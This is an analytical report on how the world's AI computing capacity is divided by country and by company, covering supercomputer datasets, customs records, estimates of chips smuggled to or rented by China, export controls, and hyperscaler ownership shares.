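These shares may not hold for the whole world, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. The coverage is also very uneven. The dataset includes 20% to 37% of all H100s made by the end of 2024, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It covers 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the dataset probably overstates the shares of countries with large public systems.

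The shares can still be accurate despite low coverage if coverage is equally low everywhere. To check this, Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with estimates of all Chinese capacity by the market research firm IDC. Their data covered 10% to 20% of that capacity, about the same proportion as for the world. This is decent evidence that China's 15% share is not far off, though the range is wide enough that the true share could be much higher or lower.

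Bianchini and colleagues cite the 75% and 15% as shares of global AI supercomputing power, but these figures are shares of a sample. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns in the notes to a chart based on Epoch AI's data that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and Chinese operators disclose little. The American figures are also lower bounds because the data are incomplete, so the dataset understates China's share only if Chinese machines are harder to find than American ones.

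The same issue makes it hard to interpret the dataset's most surprising result, which is that China's share rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling to 15%. Pilz and colleagues do not know whether the rise was real. Suppose that China had 25% of the world's capacity in 2022, and that the dataset covered 20% of Chinese capacity but only 10% of capacity elsewhere. It would then include 5% of the world total from China (0.25 × 20%) and 7.5% from other countries (0.75 × 10%), so China's share would appear to be 5 / 12.5, or 40%. Both coverage rates are within the range that Pilz and colleagues estimate for the dataset as a whole.

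A single machine could also have shifted the result. Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer that started up in 2021, was the first in the dataset to have more than 100,000 AI chips. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count its processors as AI chips, because they mainly serve as general-purpose processors, but included the machine.

The later fall is easier to believe because the United States banned sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, and American companies began buying H100s in large numbers a few months later. Pilz and colleagues considered whether growing secrecy among Chinese owners had caused the fall, and concluded that secrecy had not affected their coverage.

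### Following chips through customs

Epoch AI avoids the problem of unannounced machines by tracking chips. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced on 27 October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the silicon to its memory and sealing the two into a finished part. Chips bound for any other country therefore appear in customs records. China's own chips are the main exception, so the explorer also needs production data.

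Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the page's launch, 何 (2026) reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China had about 18% of AI chips by number. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution.

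The 72% and 78% figures are compatible because the first is cumulative and the second covers only recent additions. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the first half of 2026 supplied a little over a third of the capacity sold since 2022. The United States must then have received about 69% of the capacity sold before 2026 for its overall share to be 72%. Yet 何 also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of leading-edge capacity at the end of 2025. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same chips, but a six-point gap between estimates from one organisation suggests that differences of two or three points are not meaningful.

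China's two figures can also both be right. Imagine that the world has 100 AI chips with a combined capacity of 100 units, and that both percentages cover the same period:

1. China has 18 chips that supply 10 units, or 0.56 units each.
2. Other countries have 82 chips that supply 90 units, or 1.10 units each.
3. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere (0.56 / 1.10 = 0.51).

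The average can be that low even if some Chinese chips are fast. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules, and it has only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed. Nine H20s and nine H100s add up to 10.35 H100-equivalents, an average of 0.58 per chip. The number of chips is useful for estimating how many servers a country has to house, but the capacity figure is much better for estimating how much AI it could train or run.

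Estimating computing capacity from customs records takes a lot of interpretation because the records were not designed for it. A declaration gives a product code and a value, but the code is often too broad. The six-digit codes that countries share put AI chips in the same category as many other integrated circuits (Federal Reserve, 2026). More detailed national codes can also be misleading. Imports under the American code for GPUs are far smaller than expected from the number of chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. One likely reason is that many GPUs arrive inside finished servers, which importers declare as computers.

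Chips often end up in a different country from the one they first reach. Mexico supplied 34.5% of American server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan's 36%, according to a Banamex study covered in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Many of the parts had come from Taiwan. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan, led by computer servers, grew by 146% in the year to June 2026.

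Suppose Taiwan exports $100 million of AI hardware, of which $60 million goes straight to the United States and $40 million goes to Mexican factories that assemble it and send it on. Going by Taiwan's records alone, Mexico would appear to have 40% of the hardware, although none of it stays there. Adding up both countries' exports would count the $40 million twice, giving a total of at least $140 million. An analyst has to subtract what each country re-exports, which requires reliable records on both sides of the border.

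Importers' and exporters' trade records sometimes disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Innocent mismatches are common in trade statistics, partly because importers often report where goods were made and exporters report where they are sending them. But smuggling would also produce a sixfold gap like this in a product under export controls.

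Even a perfect customs count would show only where chips are, not who uses them. Chinese companies rent many chips abroad. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

If the United States has received 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 and China 10%, the other 18% has gone to the rest of the world. Any breakdown of that 18% by country is mostly guesswork. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025.

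The European Union had just under 5% of the 16-bit performance in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. The true share could be lower, because public machines are easier to find and Europe has many of them. The largest of these, JUPITER at Germany's Jülich research centre, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each as fast as an H100. Together they make up 0.1% of the world total.

Pilz and colleagues say Britain, Germany and Japan play marginal roles in AI supercomputing, although all three have long been important in conventional supercomputing. Japan's Fugaku machine, for example, led the Top500 from 2020 until 2022 but runs entirely on general-purpose processors rather than AI chips.

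India's government said in late 2025 that it had gathered about 38,000 AI chips into a subsidised pool for researchers and start-ups. Even if every one matched an H100, which some do not, they would make up about 0.2% of the world total. Private data centres in India hold more chips, but there seems to be no good public count.

The gap between planned and installed computing capacity is especially wide in the Gulf. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about half of what all the world's AI chips would have drawn at full power at the start of 2026. In November 2025, the United States approved far smaller exports, allowing G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the two purchases would total about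 175,000 H100-equivalents, or just under 1% of the world total. The plans may also be delayed. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Southeast Asia may have more computing capacity than the Gulf, but records for the region are poor. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents chips to Chinese customers, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald. At $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. If most of them are in the region, Megaspeed's purchases alone gave Southeast Asia around 1% of the world total.

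Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials lacked proper records of chip customers and had asked the United States for the names of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Any estimate of Malaysia's share therefore has to rely on other countries' records, or on the same trade data that differ from China's by a factor of six.

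### Electricity and cloud regions

Data centres' electricity use is another rough measure of where computing happens, and it covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. The United States accounted for 45% of that (about 187 terawatt-hours), China for 25% (about 104) and Europe for 15% (about 62). Data centres can use a large share of a small country's electricity even if they account for little of the world total. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office.

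China's share of data-centre electricity is more than twice its share of AI computing capacity. The two shares can differ because most data-centre electricity goes to things other than AI chips. At full power, the world's AI chips would have drawn 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Over a year, that comes to 88 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what all data centres used in 2024. Countries with older chips, or where cooling takes more power, also use more electricity for the same amount of computation. Electricity figures are therefore better for judging the strain on a country's grid than for ranking countries by AI computing capacity.

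*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute, sorts countries by the best AI chips that the public can rent there. It uses the chips that the largest cloud providers list for each of their cloud regions, which are groups of data centres offered to customers as one location. "Compute North" countries have chips suitable for training advanced models, while "Compute South" countries have older or weaker ones that are more useful for running finished models. "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in the public cloud.

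Most countries are in the last group. A later Oxford count, which The New York Times published in June 2025, found AI data centres in only 32 countries, about 16% of the world's total. More than 150 countries had none, including nearly all of those in Africa.

The surveys do not measure quantity, so a country with one small cloud region counts the same as a country with dozens of huge ones. They also leave out chips that companies, universities and governments keep for their own use, so JUPITER and Colossus would not show up. A "desert" can therefore contain some AI chips, though probably not many. People there can still rent computing power from abroad, but their government has little say over the machines, and a foreign government can cut off access.

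The table sets the measures side by side. Only the rows on AI supercomputers and chip imports estimate how AI computing capacity is divided.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 1986–2010 | Storage, communication and computing capacity of digital devices | Inequality rose, then began to fall | Ends before the AI boom |
| Top500, November 2019 | 64-bit speed of the 500 fastest machines entered | US over 37%, China 32% | Owners can decline to enter |
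| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025, at 16 bits | AI supercomputers found in public sources | US 75%, China 15%, EU 5% | Covers 10–20% of capacity |
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025, in H100-equivalents | The same machines, at each chip's lowest precision down to 8 bits | China at most 11% | Same low coverage |
| Epoch AI, since 2022, by capacity | AI chips by the country where they end up | US 72%, China 10% | Depends on broad product codes and tracing re-exports |
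| Epoch AI, by number of chips | Chips, regardless of speed | China 18% | Counts slow and fast chips equally |
| International Energy Agency, 2024 | Electricity used by all data centres | US 45%, China 25%, Europe 15% | Mostly reflects uses other than AI |
| Oxford count, 2025 | Countries with AI chips in the public cloud | 32 countries | Ignores quantity and private machines |

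## How much AI computing capacity does China have?

China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025, a little over 9% of the world total. Roughly a third of that capacity had arrived in breach of American export controls. Chinese companies were also renting perhaps half a million to a million H100-equivalents abroad. Nobody has counted all these chips, so any total combines estimates of very different quality.

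| Source | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and chips made in China | about 1.2 million | Fair: company revenue and models of production |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Poor: court cases and press investigations |
| Chips rented abroad | roughly 500,000 to 1.1 million | Very poor: scattered disclosures and assumptions |

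The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The first row follows from the report's estimate that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents was about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. The last row is a rough calculation, explained below.

### Legal imports

The American export rule of October 2022 covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800, which were about as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the banned models. A second rule in October 2023 covered those chips too, and Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

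China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 1.5 million chips, each equal to 15% of an H100, for a total of around 220,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion understates how well the H20 runs finished models, because the H20 moves data to and from memory faster than an H100.

The United States lifted its restriction on H20 sales in July 2025, but China then restricted purchases. In December the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. Three million H200s would provide more computing capacity than China can produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis. They would also provide more than China's total capacity at the end of 2025. But approval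 does not guarantee deliveries, and in April 2026 Epoch AI was still unsure how much the looser rules would increase legal shipments.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also slower, averaging 0.59 H100-equivalents each in 2026, compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's. By these estimates, Huawei's 2026 output will total 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the ends of Somala's intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

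The 4% figure leaves out Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese designers. But many of the chips counted as Chinese contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms built up a large stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory before an export ban in December 2024, and Somala expects it to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

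Other analysts are more optimistic about Chinese production. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expects SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to expand its advanced production from 45,000 to 80,000 silicon wafers a month by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, and a wafer has room for about 145 such pieces. If half of them work, each wafer yields about 36 chips, and a tenth of the expanded capacity would be enough for about 3.5 million chips a year, more than twice Huawei's expected output for 2026. But the chips would also need memory, which is in shorter supply than the silicon.

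Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, a consultancy report, estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew 13.9-fold in nine quarters, from $340 million to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. It expects China to become nearly self-sufficient in AI chips in 2027 or 2028. The revenue figure is consistent with Somala's count. At $20,000 per chip, the price he assumes for one version of the Ascend 950, $4.73 billion would buy about 237,000 chips, close to the average of 200,000 a quarter that he estimates for 2025. The two forecasts differ, and Somala's is more persuasive because he models the memory supply year by year, whereas a revenue trend that began from a very low base is a weak guide to what happens when a stockpile runs out. Even in a scenario he considers optimistic for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what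 he expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Satellite images provide independent evidence of where some of Huawei's chips go. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. The analysts estimate each building's electrical capacity from its cooling equipment, and count a building as running once coloured smears in the images show that its roof fans are turning. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

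Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger data center will have the computing power of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Much of the increase would come from a building that can reportedly hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that the building will be 76% full, the reported average for the area, and that each chip will be half as fast as an H100, so the building would add the equivalent of 38,000 H100s. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

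### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have to divert chips from a legitimate supply chain and then resell them to buyers in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the quantity of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI discounts the cases because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. To account for undetected smuggling, it then divides the result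 by the share of smuggling that is detected, using a median guess of 25%.

Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known smuggling cases reached China. The total would be 520,000 if those cases are a quarter of all smuggling, 1.3 million if they are a tenth, and about 160,000 if they are 80%. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, for which there is no direct evidence. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

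The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. Journalists who investigated the market in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers. For example, 75 dealers each selling 2,000 chips a year would sell 150,000. If dealers handle 82% of the trade, Epoch AI's median assumption, the total is about 183,000 chips a year. Sales per dealer are very uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2024 and 2025 together, the median resale estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

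Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each distribution and averaging the pair, with more weight on diversion. This produced the median of 660,000 and the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though diversion had more weight, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. They may not be, because five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, though these are small, and some of the servers that journalists saw on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

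Earlier estimates are lower but well within the range. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, so the three estimates don't independently confirm one another. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models.

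Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion, which offers a partial check on Epoch AI's median estimate. If the full difference was spent on AI servers at $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, it bought 64,000 to 80,000 chips, equivalent to between 64,000 and 200,000 H100s depending on the model. This route alone could account for 10% to 30% of Epoch AI's median. However, the gap is a poor guide to the total, and ordinary servers or innocent mismatches in the records could explain part of it.

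C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified much smaller quantities. Chinese government records covering July 2025 to January 2026 show universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have held about 450 chips, less than a tenth of a per cent of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its findings are good evidence that these routes exist but are of almost no use for estimating how many chips pass along them.

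Smuggling seems to have continued in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Assuming that is the power of complete servers, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the chips are all H100s, or 2.1 million if they are all B200s. The article also finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Importers and exporters record trade differently, so the mismatch alone proves only that servers travelled through other countries. The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, about what an eight-chip AI server costs and far more than an ordinary one. At $400,000 per eight-chip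 server, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them legally. TechSpot explains that American rules stopped exports of the chips to China but did not stop data centres in permitted countries from buying them and selling access to Chinese customers. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" would have restricted such leasing, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025 before it took full effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese firms could also rent from data centres in the United States.

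Rented capacity is the least certain part of China's total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power, but King assumed that share rather than taking it from customer records. Sixty per cent of 1.9 million H100-equivalents is about 1.1 million. Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power implies a smaller amount. If China has 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories and 660,000 from smugglers, renting another 540,000 would make smuggled and rented chips exactly half of the total.

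Smuggling and renting are also hard to tell apart. If Megaspeed's 50,000 apparently missing chips are in a Malaysian data centre that nobody has inspected, they belong in the rental row of the table. The estimate of chips inside China would then fall, but if Chinese customers rent these chips, the computing power available to Chinese companies would hardly change.

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had already imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. Nanos and colleagues write that some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly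 trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad may therefore shrink quickly, whereas chips already inside China are much harder to take away. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further by treating remote access itself as an export and making cloud companies verify their customers.

### Why the American lead ranges from 7 to 1 to 10 to 1

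Analysts agree that the United States is far ahead of China in AI computing capacity, but they give different ratios. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026) that the five leading American developers have about ten times as much computing power as the five leading Chinese ones, and that the ratio for all use in each country is nearer eight to one.

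Uncertainty about smuggling is enough to produce most of this spread. If the United States had 72% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it had 14.4 million. If smuggling was at the low end of Epoch AI's range, China had 1.5 million, and the United States had almost ten times as much capacity. The ratio was a little under eight to one at the median estimate and about five to one at the high end.

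The ratio also depends on whether analysts count the chips in a country, the chips its companies own or the chips they use. As a hypothetical example, the world has 100 units of capacity, with 72 in the United States, 10 in China and 18 elsewhere. American companies own all the capacity in the United States and 12 of the 18 units elsewhere, and Chinese companies own all the capacity in China and one of the 18. Chinese companies rent four units from American owners. The top five American developers use 40% of the capacity available to American users, and the top five Chinese developers use 20% of the capacity available to Chinese users.

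| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Chips its companies own | 84 | 11 | 7.6 to 1 |
| Chips its companies use | 80 | 15 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Chips its top five developers use | 32 | 3 | 10.7 to 1 |

Renting narrows the gap in computing power between the countries, but the gap between their leading developers can still be wide if China spreads its chips across more organisations. The ratio between the leading developers' computing power is the most useful measure for forecasting which country will train the best model. The total computing power each country uses, including rented chips, matters more for how widely it can deploy AI, and the chips' location matters most to a government that wants to seize them or cut off their power.

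The eight-to-one ratio of American to Chinese use is hard to reconcile with large Chinese rentals abroad. It would limit Chinese users to at most a ninth of the world total, or about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With 1.9 million inside China, fewer than 400,000 would be left for rentals. The ratio fits better if it describes late 2026, because China's share has probably fallen. Huawei's 2026 output and the 220,000 chips suggested by trade data would bring the total inside China to about 3.3 million, or 6% to 7% of a world stock 2.6 times as large as a year earlier. Other Chinese chipmakers and legal imports would raise that share somewhat.

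Counting all data centres makes the countries look much closer. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 and China just over 24, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Like the electricity figures, these include ordinary servers, so they are a better guide to each country's ability to house and power new AI chips than to how many it has.

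### Have the export controls worked?

One reading is that the controls widened the gap. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they substantially slowed China's progress in AI and semiconductors, despite loopholes that officials took months to close. RAND argues that China still produces competitive models because controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can stop an individual training run. Prices support the claim that chips are scarce. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Downing reported that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300 had risen to $2.8 million. Buyers would not pay such premiums if Chinese chips were good substitutes. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed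 sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

But the controls explain only part of the gap, because Chinese companies also have less money. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Without any controls, China would probably have more Nvidia chips than it has now but still far fewer than the United States.

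Alternatively, the controls may have sped up Chinese chipmaking by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. As Somala describes it, developers who are short of chips could move their work to Ascend and run into faults in its software. Huawei would then fix the faults, and the improved product would attract more developers. So far the effect seems weak. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Beijing was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway.

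Both readings can be right, since they mostly concern different controls. The ban on selling finished AI chips creates demand for Huawei's products, while the bans on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how many it can supply. The dispute over the H200 is about which effect is stronger. If Huawei could soon meet Chinese demand, selling H200s might slow it down by taking its customers. If memory and manufacturing will limit its output for years, as Somala and McGuire expect, H200 sales would mostly add to China's computing capacity. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales help Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term.

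## Which companies own AI chips, and who uses them?

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. The five leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the capacity that was running. The figures for use are less certain than those for ownership, because companies disclose more about their chip purchases than about how they use the chips.

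### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI starts from its estimates of chip sales and divides each designer's chips among the buyers. This is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, since through 2025 nearly all of them belonged to the company that commissioned them. Nvidia has many customers, and Epoch AI splits its sales roughly like this:

1. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. For most of 2025 it put large cloud companies at about half. That group seems to leave out Meta, so the five hyperscalers together probably accounted for over 55%.
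2. Analysts estimate how much each customer buys. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. From several such estimates, Epoch AI gives Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Meta 11%.
3. Epoch AI checks these shares against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%.
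4. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less than other customers. If half of all sales carry a 10% discount, the average price is 95% of the full price and the hyperscalers pay 90%, so they get about 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

The estimate of the five companies' combined share is more reliable than the split between them, because Nvidia's statements constrain the total, while the split depends on analysts' figures from 2024 and early 2025 that Epoch AI has extended to later quarters. Only one outside estimate exists for Oracle. Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google equal shares of Nvidia's 2025 sales, about 9% each, although either company may have bought less from Nvidia as it made more of its own chips.

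In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI had earlier put the five hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Two-thirds of the uncorrected total of 21 million is 14 million, which is 70% of the corrected total of 20 million, so the correction could explain most of the difference from today's 71%. In both versions, the share rose seven or eight points from early 2024.

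### The largest owners

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or around five million H100-equivalents. TPUs provided almost four million of these, with an uncertainty interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The other hyperscalers relied mostly on Nvidia chips.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million |
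|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million (by subtraction) | 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases only | over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million (by subtraction) | 17% |

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Estimates of its chip count are unusually good because it publishes its power capacity. It had about 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Each new chip, with its share of the server and network, uses roughly 2,000 watts, so the extra 490 megawatts would run another 245,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that a fleet of this size would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

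xAI, the developer of the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. It was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. Epoch AI credits it with all of its Colossus 2 data centre, although outside investors own part of it. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, to show who controls the chips, and warns against using the figures to value a company's assets.

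The last row of the table includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories and most of the chips smuggled into China. It also includes many "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States promote in the national interest. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but companies, not governments, own most of them.

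### Public and private supercomputers

Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of AI computing power. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The fastest system at the start of 2019 was Summit, a research machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus, with more than 50 times Summit's performance.

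The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. Over six years, that is nearly 390-fold growth for companies and 47-fold for the public sector. Companies had more money and a commercial reason to spend it.

The true private share is probably above 80%, because the dataset misses more company machines than public ones. Companies may have been just as secretive in 2019, so the size of the increase since then is less certain than the current private share.

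### Who uses the chips

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI counts a developer as using the working chips it has access to, even if some sit idle at times. It estimates this number by adding the chips the developer rents to those the developer's parent company sets aside for it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
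|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total and a guess at the split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A memo by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total and a guess at the split |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements and data-centre tracking |

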